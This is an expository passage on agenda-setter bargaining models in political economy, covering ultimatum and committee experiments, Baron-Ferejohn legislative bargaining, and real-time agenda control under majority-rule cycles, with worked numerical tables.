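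Biasi and colleagues estimate that voters and districts have partly different preferences, with voters favouring new capacity such as classrooms and districts favouring upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000 California gave districts more freedom by lowering the majority required for school bonds from two-thirds to 55 per cent, which made the pivotal voter someone keener on spending. In a simulation that keeps the two-thirds rule, districts invest substantially less and student achievement grows 19 per cent less, while house prices grow about as much as they did in reality. Biasi and colleagues take the house price result as a sign that the extra spending was efficient. Giving the setter more power need not hurt voters if the old rule was blocking worthwhile projects. They assume that districts are setters, though, so their research does not test the setter model against a rival.

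### Refusing a low offer

Nobody can observe the largest budget an Oregon voter would have accepted. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by paying participants according to the outcome, so the experimenter knows how much each would receive without a deal.

The simplest such experiment is the *ultimatum game*. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. This is the 100-point example from the beginning with both fallbacks set to zero, so the theory predicts that the proposer keeps nearly everything.

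In practice, however, the most common result is a fair share, and responders often refuse low offers, according to *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood*, a drug trial that used the game as a behavioural test. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, 27 participants faced offers ranging from half of the money to a tenth. They refused about a third of all offers, and refused more often when the division was less equal. One small experiment is weak evidence of how often people in general refuse, but the pattern is typical.

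A proposer who expects such refusals has a selfish reason to be generous. Suppose half of all responders would accept 20 points out of 100, and 95 per cent would accept 40. A proposer who offers 20 earns 40 points on average (half of 80), while one who offers 40 earns 57 (95 per cent of 60). Generous offers alone therefore cannot show that proposers care about fairness. Refusals are more informative because the responder gives up money by refusing.

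### Committees with one proposer

Committee experiments add a vote and more responders. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014) reviews a long series of them. When every member could make proposals and there was an option that no majority would replace, committees usually chose an outcome near that option. This supports the open-competition benchmark.

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, then let only one committee member make proposals. Business students in committees of five had to choose a point on a plane. Each student had an ideal point and earned more credit toward a course grade the closer the committee's choice was to it. In committees where anyone could propose an amendment, the choice was on average 2.2 units from the point that majority rule should produce.

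In eight other committees, only one member, the "convener", could make formal proposals. The convener's ideal point was 131 units from the majority-rule point. If the committee agreed on nothing, the outcome would be a point so far away that all five members would have preferred the convener's ideal. A setter with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer should have been able to move the outcome the full 131 units. The conveners moved it about 50 units on average. In one committee the outcome did not move at all, and the most successful convener moved it about 85 units.

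The conveners had power, but less than the single-offer model predicts. One reason may be that a convener who lost a vote could make another proposal, which gave the other members some incentive to hold out.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this possibility. Some setters could make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, others could try again, and a third set of committees had an open agenda. The setters knew how much every member would be paid under each outcome, while the members knew only their own payments. The setters therefore had the information they needed to find the most favourable proposal that a majority would accept.

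The committees again chose outcomes near the median when the agenda was open. When a setter controlled the agenda, outcomes moved in the setter's favour, but less than the theory predicts, because setters offered other members significantly more than their fallbacks. Whether the setter had one offer or several made no difference. Eavey and Miller concluded that an agenda monopoly lets the setter bargain with a committee but not impose an outcome on it. They saw this as evidence against Niskanen's picture of a bureau that dictates to a passive legislature.

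Members could, however, argue and haggle before voting, and Palfrey suggests this may explain why a single offer gave setters no extra advantage. Members could try to form a common front, and a persuasive setter might do better than a shy one. The subjects also had no chance to gain experience. As of 2014 Palfrey knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment with the simpler procedures now common in experimental economics. But a later experiment by Arthur Lupia had a similar result. When voters had full information, the setter gained from controlling the proposal but could not take everything.

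Palfrey also notes that two groups of researchers ran the first ultimatum and setter experiments at about the same time, without knowing of each other's work. Both groups found that people only partly exploit the right to propose.

### Adding a second setter

In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) used three-person committees to test whether adding another setter would remedy the excessive power of a single one. Duplicating the setter was not enough by itself to make the outcomes more efficient. The result depended on how many setters there were and how much they and the committee members could communicate. This fits Romer and Rosenthal's caution that a rival source of proposals might only create another setter.

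Loyalty can also limit competition between setters. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, gave groups two setters and two issues to settle. Members would not join a new coalition if it required them to vote against the interests of their earlier partners. A setter with a better offer may therefore fail to win over someone who has already made a deal. The coalitions and decisions did not fit either pure self-interest or a wish to be fair to the whole group.

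Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, compared outsiders who controlled a committee's agenda with outsiders who had a monopoly on information. Either advantage could move the committee away from the majority's preferred outcome, but having both did not necessarily help more than having one. Altfeld and Miller suggest that experts succeed by winning trust, which agenda setters may destroy by bargaining combatively.

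### Why setters get less than predicted

If people refuse low offers because they think them unfair, the model can account for this by raising the least a responder will accept, but the form of the fairness rule matters. In the earlier 100-point example, A makes one offer and gets nothing if it fails. The table compares a purely self-interested B with three other responders. One accepts only offers at least 10 points above the fallback, one refuses anything below 30, and one requires at least the fallback plus 40 per cent of the surplus.

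| B's fallback | Self-interested B accepts | B wants a 10-point gain | B refuses less than 30 | B wants 40% of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 43 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 67 |

If B has a fixed minimum of 30, lowering the fallback below 30 does not help A. In the other cases a lower fallback still helps A, but if B wants a share of the surplus, A gains only 0.6 points for every point B loses. We cannot tell from the ultimatum games above which rule people follow, because the fallback in them is always zero. Oregon's proposals varied with the fallback, so a fixed idea of a fair budget cannot fully explain them.

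Experiments show that refusals depend on more than the amount offered. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, proposers chose between two divisions, one of which kept eight units for themselves and offered two to the responder. Responders refused the offer of two most often when the other option had been an even split, and much less often when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten. Refusing meant giving up two units in both cases, but the proposer's choice looked different. A setter who has passed over a widely acceptable budget may therefore meet more resistance than one whose other choices were worse.

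Expectations also matter. Participants in *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* refused more unfair offers from a group they expected to be generous than from one they expected to be stingy. For the setter model, this means the least a person will accept may depend on past offers and what others usually get, even if the reversion point stays the same.

A fairness explanation is harder to apply to Eavey and Miller's committees, because members did not know what the setter or anyone else would earn. They could object to a proposal that paid them badly, but not judge whether the setter was taking too much. The setters could tell, and some may have taken less for that reason, while others may have done so to be sure of winning.

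In another experiment that Palfrey describes, Eavey and Miller designed three-person committees in which the fair outcome differed from the one that self-interested voting should produce. Eight of ten committees chose the fair outcome. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein later offered an explanation that does not require members to care about fairness: members may ignore differences in payment that are too small to matter to them. Using a threshold estimated from their own experiment, Salant and Goodstein found that both outcomes in the Eavey and Miller committees were stable. If they are right, setters have to offer a noticeable improvement over the fallback, as in the table's third column. The reversion point then has the same effect as in the original model, except that the setter gets a little less.

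A different motive is spite, where a responder refuses in order to hurt the proposer. A spiteful responder should care how much the proposer would lose. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision* compared the ultimatum game with a version in which a refusal cost the responder money but did not punish the proposer. People refused unequal offers more often when they could punish, but they still refused some when refusing did not punish the proposer, so a wish to punish explains only part of the behaviour.

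In the original example, A's own fallback had no effect on the offer, so long as a deal was worthwhile. This basic result would change if B enjoyed hurting A, because refusing would be more attractive when A had more to lose, and A would have to offer more. A school board whose members' jobs depend on the budget might then be more vulnerable to a protest vote than one with other sources of money. Voters in a large referendum can also act on spite more easily than a responder in the laboratory. One vote almost never decides the result, so voting no out of anger is very unlikely to leave the voter worse off.

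People may also turn down offers in order to build a reputation for toughness, as the testosterone trial's description of the game suggests. This is compatible with self-interest if they expect to meet the same proposer again, or if future proposers will hear about the refusal, because refusing now can then bring better offers later. But the model has only one offer and no later rounds, so this explanation applies better to school boards and legislatures that face the same voters or presidents year after year. It also does not easily explain why a responder's answer should depend on what else the proposer could have offered, since someone who only wanted to look tough could refuse two units out of ten in every case.

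The last possibility is error, since voters may misunderstand a proposal and setters may misjudge voters. Ladha and colleagues estimated that a typical error by an Oregon setter was only about $40 per student on a budget of $957, yet 42 of the 111 districts lost the first vote. When a setter asks for the most that voters will accept, even a small mistake can lose the vote. A sensible setter therefore asks for less, which makes the outcome look more generous to voters than the setter intended. Experience and better information should bring outcomes closer to the model's prediction if error is the main reason, but better information about what the setter gains could make refusals more common if the main reason is fairness.

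## Dividing the gains among several parties

The only responder in an ultimatum game can block any offer, but a single responder in a group that decides by majority can't, because the setter can get the missing vote from someone else. The choice of partners matters most when the group is dividing a sum of money. A school budget is the same for everyone in the district, but a division of money can give one member a large share and another nothing, so the setter can give shares only to the members whose votes it needs.

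### Buying the cheapest votes

Suppose a proposal needs *k* yes votes, including the setter's own, and the setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The setter picks the *k* − 1 responders with the lowest reservation values, pays each of them exactly that amount and gives the others nothing. If *V* is the sum and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the responders' reservation values from lowest to highest, the setter keeps

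*V* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ₋₁).

The offer is worth making if this is more than the setter's own reservation value.

Suppose five parties can share 100 points. The setter's reservation value is 10, and the responders' are 5, 10, 20 and 25. The five values add up to 70, so the surplus is 30.

| Yes votes needed | Setter pays | Setter keeps | Setter's gain over its own 10 | Excluded parties' loss |
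|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 85 | 55 |
| 3 | 15 | 85 | 75 | 45 |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 55 | 25 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

If three votes are enough, the setter offers 5 and 10 to the two responders with the lowest reservation values and keeps 85. The other two responders would have had 20 and 25 without a deal, so they lose 45 between them. The setter's gain of 75 is the surplus of 30 plus those 45 points. If all five must agree, the setter gives the other four their reservation values, 60 in total, and keeps 40, which is its own 10 plus the surplus.

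A deal can pass even when it makes the group poorer. Suppose the sum to divide is 60, ten less than the parties would get in total without a deal. If the deal needs three votes, the setter still pays 15 and keeps 45, more than the 10 it would get without a deal. If it needs five, the setter would have to pay the others all 60, so it makes no offer.

The decision rule also affects whether a good reservation value helps a party. It protects a party that holds a veto, but it can lead the setter to leave out a party without one. Under unanimity, the responder with a reservation value of 25 gets 25, and would get 26 if its fallback improved by a point. When three votes suffice, the same responder gets nothing. It would do better with a reservation value of 7, because the setter would then seek its vote instead of the vote of the responder who requires 10. If the responder with a reservation value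 of 25 held a veto under the three-vote rule, the setter would have to give it 25, plus 5 to another responder for the third vote, and would keep 70.

The responder with 25 might try to get back into the deal by promising to vote yes for only 7. The setter has no reason to believe this, because once the setter relied on that vote, the responder could vote no and collect 25. The responder needs some way to bind itself before the offer, such as an enforceable contract.

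The formula also assumes that each responder votes as if its vote decided the result. Without this assumption, a setter might offer everyone nothing and still win. If each responder expected all the others to vote yes, voting no would not change the result, so no responder would have a reason to do it.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, give bankruptcy as an example of bargaining with unequal fallbacks. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company and sometimes its creditors can propose plans to reorganise the business. If the plans keep failing, the court may have the company liquidated, and creditors are then paid in order of legal priority. Senior creditors therefore have a high reservation value, while junior creditors may get nothing. Since a plan needs only a qualified majority of creditors, the junior creditors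 could in principle join forces against the senior ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that the law's further conditions for a plan may help to prevent this.

### When a failed offer brings a new proposer

In a legislature, when one proposal fails, a different member often makes another. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, developed the standard model of this process. In its basic version, each of *n* members is equally likely to be chosen to propose a division of a fixed sum. The members vote on the proposal without amending it. If a majority approves, bargaining ends. Otherwise, a proposer is chosen at random again. Members value a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so δ = 1 means they are perfectly patient.

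In this model, a proposer has agenda-setting power for only one vote, and a failed offer leads to no fixed outcome. Members therefore have to work out what a no vote is worth. A set of class notes on the article, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, shows the calculation in a few steps.

Assume that members follow the same strategy in every round. Before the next draw they are all in the same position, and the next proposal will pass and distribute the whole sum. Each member can therefore expect an average share of 1/*n* from the next round, which is worth δ/*n* today. A member votes for any offer of at least δ/*n*. If *n* is odd, the proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides its own, pays δ/*n* for each of them, and keeps

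1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With five patient members, the proposer keeps 1 − 4/10, or 60 per cent. Two partners get 20 per cent each and the other two members get nothing. In any future round, a member has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 60 per cent, a two-in-five chance of being a partner and getting 20 per cent, and a two-in-five chance of getting nothing. The average is 12 + 8 = 20 per cent, which equals the share the proposer must offer for a vote.

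The proposer's share is two-thirds in a group of three and falls towards one-half as the group grows. Impatience raises this share because members who dislike waiting will accept less now. With five members and δ = 0.8, the proposer keeps 68 per cent.

A member's *continuation value* is what that member can expect if the current proposal fails. It plays the same role as the reversion point in the single-offer model, since members compare the proposal with it and the proposer offers no more than it. If the five members voted only once and would get nothing if the proposal failed, the proposer could keep all 100 per cent. With further rounds possible, the proposer has to give 20 per cent to each of two other members, or 40 per cent in total. A continuation value depends on what everyone will do later rather than being fixed by law, so members can misjudge it.

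### Knowing who proposes next

The 60 per cent result holds only if nobody knows who will propose next. If members do know, the first proposer can do much better. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, illustrate this with three people who divide a sum by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if she fails, then Carol if he fails too. If all three fail, each gets a fixed fallback payoff. Suppose the sum is 100 and the fallbacks are 10 for Alice, 20 for Bob and 60 for Carol. The table works backwards from the last round.

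| Round | Proposer | Cheapest vote | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carol | Alice's, for 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | Bob | Alice's, for 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | Alice | Carol's, for 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Carol has the best fallback and makes the last proposal, yet she ends up with nothing. Because she would be in a strong position in round 3, Bob would have to offer her too much to win her vote in round 2, so he would leave her out. Alice knows this and can win Carol's vote in round 1 without offering her anything.

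Ali, Bernheim and Fan prove a general version in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (2014). If a proposal needs *k* votes, fewer than the whole group, and members can always rule out at least *k* people as the next proposer, then the first proposer takes everything, however patient the members are. The people ruled out expect little from the next round, because the next proposer will also seek votes from those who will accept the least. They will therefore accept little now, and there are enough of them to pass a proposal.

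Requiring members to take turns proposing can produce a less equal division than choosing proposers by lottery. A unanimity rule prevents this, because the first proposer must then give the next one a share in return for agreeing. Ali and colleagues also find that the first proposer has to share if several members hold vetoes or if others can amend the proposal.

### Unequal fallbacks and the decision rule

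Miller and colleagues combine the random proposer with fixed fallbacks. After a failed proposal, bargaining either continues with a newly drawn proposer or breaks down, in which case each member gets its own reservation value. The smallest share a member will accept for its vote is then a weighted average of what it expects from further bargaining and its reservation value.

Suppose three members with reservation values of 0, 0 and 60 are dividing 100 points, and each failed proposal carries a one-in-three risk of breakdown. If agreement must be unanimous, each member gets, on average, its reservation value plus a third of the 40-point surplus, or about 13, 13 and 73 points.

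Under majority rule, the member with 60 needs about 37 to vote for a proposal, compared with 25 for each of the others, so the others never include it. It gets something only when it is the proposer, which happens one time in three. It then keeps 75, so its average payoff is 25, while the others average 37.5.

This member would get 60 points if bargaining broke down at once, but it can't force a breakdown. If it votes against a proposal that then fails, there is still a two-in-three chance of another round, in which somebody else will probably propose and leave it out. It would therefore accept 37 points. So the least a party should accept can be lower than its reservation value, unlike in the single-offer model.

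To test the theory, Miller and colleagues ran ten sessions with 24 students each at the University of the Basque Country in Bilbao. Half of the sessions used majority rule and half used unanimity. Each student played 30 games in changing groups of three, ten games with each of three sets of reservation values. The sum was always 100 tokens, the surplus was 40 and the risk of breakdown was one-third. All players knew each other's reservation values.

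| Reservation values | Rule | Predicted average payoffs | Actual average payoffs | First proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 | 78% |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 30% |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 | 79% |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 38% |

A high reservation value is clearly an advantage under unanimity. Under majority rule it is a disadvantage, but a smaller one than predicted, and only the member with a reservation value of 60 did clearly worse than the others in the statistical tests. When the two responders had different reservation values and the proposer paid only one of them, the proposer chose the one with the lower value 85 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent in the last ten games. But about a third of proposals gave something to everyone,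 which reduced the disadvantage for members with high reservation values.

Under unanimity, having a strong fallback of 60 raised a member's payoff, but that member won none of the surplus. It averaged slightly less than the 60 it would have received if every negotiation had broken down immediately. Other proposers offered it only 51 on average, which it had good reason to refuse. When it made the proposal, it most often asked for 70 and offered the others 15 each, and 70 per cent of those proposals failed.

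Even when all three members had a reservation value of 20, proposals failed much more often under unanimity, with a passage rate of 46 per cent against 77 per cent under majority rule. This may be partly because members lose less by mistakenly voting no under unanimity. Miller and colleagues calculate that a member offered an equal third would gain only about 7 tokens if the proposal passed rather than failed, while a member offered half of the sum in a two-person coalition would gain about 22. But members with a reservation value of zero who cast the only no vote lost a substantial amount on average, so the theory's assumption that voters calculate their gains doesn't describe them well.

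With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, requiring everyone's consent makes the division less equal than majority rule would, because it preserves the inequality that the members started with. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, similarly find that unanimity can produce a less equal outcome than majority rule when members differ in how large a surplus they can make available to divide. If people bargain as the theory assumes, unanimity does guarantee that nobody ends up below their fallback.

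### Learning to exclude, but not to underpay

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model from the article *Bargaining in Legislatures* in a paper of the same title. They had groups of five students divide $25 by majority vote, and the sum shrank by a fifth after each failed proposal (δ = 0.8). The model predicts that the proposer keeps $17, two partners get $4 each and the other two members get nothing.

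The students learned to leave some members out, and in the last five of the 15 bargaining games, about 65 per cent of proposals gave two members little or nothing. But the proposers kept only $9 to $10 on average because they paid their partners well. They had reason to, since voters rejected all 66 offers below $4. Voters accepted 25 of the 36 offers from $4 to $4.99, and 113 of the 118 offers of $5 or more. An equal share of the sum was one fifth, or $5, and Frechette and colleagues think that voters used it as a rule of thumb for the least they should get.

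Voters who insisted on $5 for themselves cared about equality mainly as a standard for their own share. They readily approved proposals that left two other people with nothing.

A second experiment ran for 25 games to test whether more practice would bring the result closer to the theory. A graduate student joined each group and followed a fixed strategy of making increasingly greedy proposals. In the last three games, proposers asked for $12.05 on average. Groups rejected all three of the graduate student's proposals that came closest to the theory, which offered each partner $4 or $4.50. They accepted all three that gave the proposer $15 and each partner $5, but none of the other students ever proposed this division. The results differed from the theory both because voters rejected offers close to the predicted one and because proposers asked for less than voters would have accepted.

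Proposers got even less when another randomly chosen member could amend the proposal before the vote. They soon settled for $6 to $7, and only three of 75 late proposals gave two members next to nothing. A member who was left out might be the one chosen to amend the proposal, so proposers benefited from keeping more members satisfied.

### Harder games, more equal offers

If proposers are generous because they care about fairness, they should be equally generous in easy and difficult games. Agranov and colleagues varied the difficulty by having groups of three students divide a sum by majority vote in games of up to one, two or three rounds. Some groups were at the University of California, Irvine, and others at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), whose students have higher average scores in mathematics.

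In the one-round game, the proposer and one other member each had a fallback of 5 per cent of the sum, and the third member had 90 per cent. It was therefore easy to see which partner would accept the smaller share. The two-round game used the same fallbacks, but the member with 90 per cent never got to propose. Like Carol, this member seemed to need a large share but would actually accept the smallest, because the second proposer would have left them out. In the main three-round game, all fallbacks were zero, and members always learned one round ahead who would propose next. In theory, the first proposer gets 95 per cent in the one-round game and everything in the other two.

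The table covers the second half of each session, after the students had gained some experience. An equal offer divides the sum almost evenly among the two or three people it includes.

| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share the proposer kept, Caltech | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Average share the proposer kept, Irvine | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Equal offers, Caltech | 15% | 25% | 60% |
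| Equal offers, Irvine | 14% | 51% | 83% |
| Most profitable share to ask for, Caltech | 76% | 69% | 53% |
| Most profitable share to ask for, Irvine | 73% | 59% | 51% |

(The average shares are for first proposals that passed. The three-round figures in the last four rows are for games in which someone other than the first proposer would propose second.)

Proposers found it harder to identify the partner who would accept less as the games became longer. In two-round games at Irvine, nearly two-thirds of offers to a single partner went to the wrong person, compared with 12 per cent at Caltech. In one-round games, the inequality of a proposal had no detectable effect on votes after accounting for the voter's own share, but in three-round games it reduced support at both universities. A fixed dislike of inequality cannot easily explain why this effect appears only when the game gets harder.

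The three-round game differs from the shorter ones in more than length, which weakens the comparison. Its fallbacks are all zero, so the members look alike, and that alone may make an equal split seem more natural. The comparison between one round and two is cleaner because the fallbacks stay the same. Between those two games, the frequency of equal offers more than tripled at Irvine but increased much less at Caltech.

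First proposers gained no visible advantage when members knew who would propose next. At Irvine, Agranov and colleagues also ran three-round games in which members learned little or nothing about the next proposer. In theory, the first proposer keeps two-thirds of the sum if members know nothing about who will propose next, and all of it if they know who it will be. In the experiment, first proposers kept an average of between 41 and 44 per cent in every version. The theorem of Ali and colleagues assumes that members reason several steps ahead about what later proposers will do, and these students evidently did not, or did not expect others to.

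An equal offer can be a sensible choice for a selfish proposer who is unsure what others will accept. Suppose the sum to be divided is 1, and the proposer thinks a partner's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1 and expects to get nothing if the offer fails. An offer of *x* then passes with probability *x* and leaves the proposer 1 − *x* if it passes. The proposer's average payoff is therefore *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is one-half. If the proposer expects a share *d* after a failure, it does best by keeping (1 + *d*)/2. When *d* is 20 per cent, it keeps 60 per cent and offers 40 per cent.

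The last two rows of the table show which proposals earned the most, given how students voted. In the three-round games, proposers did best by paying one partner and keeping barely more than half. Proposers at both universities who made an offer to the theoretically weaker partner came very close to the highest average payoff available, even though they asked for about half of what the theory predicted they could get.

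## When the setter can propose again

The setter in the basic model makes only one offer, but some real setters, like Oregon's school boards, can propose again. Being able to do so could help a setter by letting it move the outcome in stages, or hurt it if voters reject an offer to hold out for a better one.

On a single line they do neither, provided that everyone knows what the others want and which round is the last. Take again a pivotal voter at 50, a setter at 90 and a reversion point of 20. In the last round the setter will propose 80 and the voter will accept, so the voter gains nothing by refusing 80 earlier. Nor can the setter use a later round to get from 80 to 90, since the voter prefers 80. (A voter whose preferences are secret may gain by refusing, because the setter may then lower the offer.)

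Extra rounds matter much more when majority preferences form a cycle. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Three voters decide by majority, the setter has no vote, and the initial reversion point is *z*, the setter's least favourite policy.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
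| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

In two-way votes, *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, each by two to one. But all three voters prefer *z* to *w*, which completes the cycle. (Also, *z* beats *x* and *y* beats *w*, both by two to one.)

### Short-sighted voters

Suppose each proposal that passes becomes the reversion point for the next vote, and voters consider only the two options in front of them. The setter first proposes *y*, which voters 2 and 3 pass. It then proposes *x*, which voters 1 and 2 pass, and finally *w*, which voters 1 and 3 pass. The setter now has its favourite policy, and every voter is worse off than at the start.

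*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) showed that such chains of majority votes link any two policies when policies vary in two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. The exception is when some policy is unbeaten, which is very unlikely. A setter who knows everyone's preferences can therefore lead short-sighted voters to almost any outcome, including one that all of them dislike. This result assumes that voters judge policies by distance from their ideal points. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended it to much more general preferences.

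The theorem does not limit how long the chain may be. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argue in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the setter often needs an impractical number of votes. They use the yolk, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. The yolk is small when the ideal points are nearly balanced around a centre.

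A single majority vote can move the outcome farther from that centre by at most the yolk's diameter. If the yolk has a radius of 1 and the setter wants to get from the centre to a point 60 units away, it needs at least 30 successful votes. Some proposals may have to swing from one side of the space to the other, and voters must be willing to approve changes they barely prefer.

The order of voting matters too. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo in the last vote. The final winner then has to beat the original reversion point directly, so the setter can do no better than they could with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example, the setter gets *y*, the only policy that beats *z*.

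### Far-sighted voters and a fixed agenda

Voters who know the whole list of proposals in advance can work out where each vote leads. In a 1984 article, presented earlier as *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that the setter can then obtain only policies that the initial reversion point does not *cover*. One policy covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second and every policy that beats the first also beats the second.

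In the example, *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*. The setter therefore cannot get *w* from a fixed agenda. It can get *x* by announcing that *x* will face *z* first and that the winner will then face *y*. Because *x* would beat *y* in the second vote and *z* would lose to *y*, the first vote is in effect a choice between *x* and *y*, and *x* wins with the votes of voters 1 and 2. Voter 1 votes against its favourite policy, *z*, because *z* would lose the second vote.

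According to Ali and colleagues, later work by McKelvey showed that under this limit a setter with a fixed agenda can reach only policies near the initial reversion point, and that the distance the setter can move policy shrinks to zero as the voters' ideal points converge. But the result assumes that the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees and legislatures, including Congress, often use other types of agenda, and that the setter has more influence over far-sighted voters when these are available.

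### Fitting each proposal to the last vote

A committee chair rarely has to publish every proposal in advance. In the model of Ali and colleagues, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, an arrangement they call *real-time agenda control*. In each of a fixed number of rounds, voters choose between the proposal and the current reversion point. The winner becomes the reversion point for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

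A setter that can propose again is more flexible than one with a fixed agenda, but it cannot commit to a later proposal that it will not want to make when the time comes. Far-sighted voters know this, so it was unclear whether the setter would gain or lose overall.

Backward induction solves the case with four policies. In the last round, the setter proposes the policy it likes best among those that beat the current reversion point: *y* if the reversion point is *z*, *x* if it is *y*, and *w* if it is *x*. If the reversion point is already *w*, the setter leaves it in place.

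With two rounds left and *z* as the reversion point, the setter again proposes *y*. Voters know that passing *y* will lead to *x* in the last round, while rejecting it will lead to *y*. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, so the proposal passes and the final outcome is *x*. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| Current reversion point | Final outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
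|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |

With three rounds, the setter moves from its worst policy to its best. It can make the same proposals it would make to short-sighted voters, but the reasons for accepting them are different.

| Round | Vote | Final outcome after a yes | Final outcome after a no | Voters in favour |
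|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* against *z* | *w* | *x* | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | *x* against *y* | *w* | *x* | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | *w* against *x* | *w* | *x* | 1 and 3 |

In round 1, voter 1 votes to replace its favourite policy with its least favourite, because doing so leads to *w*, while refusing leads to *x*. Voter 2 prefers *y* to *z* but votes no to avoid *w*. The same two voters support the setter in every round.

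All three voters would be better off if they agreed to keep *z*. But if *z* were still the reversion point in the last round, the setter would propose *y*, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it, breaking the agreement. The voters would need some way to bind themselves as a bloc, a possibility that Ali and colleagues leave for future work.

The setter would also get *w* if the first proposal to pass took effect at once, as an approved school budget does. It would propose *w* at the start. If the voters refused, two rounds would remain and the outcome would be *x*, so voters 1 and 3 would accept *w*, even though every voter prefers the policy that *w* would replace.

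### When the setter gets everything

The setter can move step by step from *z* to *w* because, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a problem with this property *manipulable*.

Their first theorem covers any finite list of policies where nobody is indifferent between any two. It assumes that voters look ahead and vote as if their own vote were decisive. If the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one, the setter gets its favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. An extra round lets the setter replace the outcome it would otherwise get with the best policy that a majority prefers to that outcome. If the problem is manipulable, each extra round improves the setter's result until it gets its favourite. With four policies, this takes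 at most three rounds.

A single dead end can keep the setter from getting *w*. Suppose majorities now prefer *x* to *w*, *x* to *z* and *w* to *y*, while the other results stay the same. If *z* is still the reversion point in the last round, the setter will propose *x*, and it will pass. Voters therefore know they can get *x*, so a majority will reject *w* however many rounds there are. The setter would do better with a fixed agenda of *w* followed by *y*. Rejecting *w* would then lead to *y*, so a majority would accept *w*. Without a binding agenda, voters would not believe a threat to propose *y*, because the setter would rather propose *x*.

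When policy has one dimension, every policy between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's is a dead end. With two dimensions, dead ends remain whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. With three or more, if everyone prefers policies closer to their own ideal point, dead ends almost always disappear.

To see why, start from any policy other than the setter's favourite and consider small sideways moves, which take the policy neither towards nor away from the setter's ideal point. These leave the setter almost as well off as before. In three dimensions the sideways moves form a plane, and there is nearly always some direction in it that a majority likes. The setter can propose a small move in that direction and add an even smaller step towards its own ideal point, so that both the majority and the setter gain. In two dimensions the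 sideways moves form only a line, and a majority may not want to move either way along it.

The condition can fail only in special cases, such as when four ideal points lie in the same plane. It holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something very different. A setter with a one- or two-dimensional proposal may therefore gain by adding another issue, even one already settled the way the setter wants.

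By the theorem, such a setter can get almost everything, but only if there are enough rounds. Each extra round can only replace one outcome with another that beats it, so the limit on each majority vote still applies. When voters nearly agree, the yolk is small, and each round can move the outcome only a short way. With a yolk of radius 1, the setter needs at least 30 rounds to move the outcome 60 units from the centre. For a committee that votes a few times before a deadline, the yolk may be a better guide to the setter's power than the theorem.

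Side payments make the setter's job much quicker. Suppose the setter and three voters divide 100 points, two of the three voters must agree, and the initial reversion point gives the voters 40, 35 and 25.

| Number of rounds | Setter gets | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
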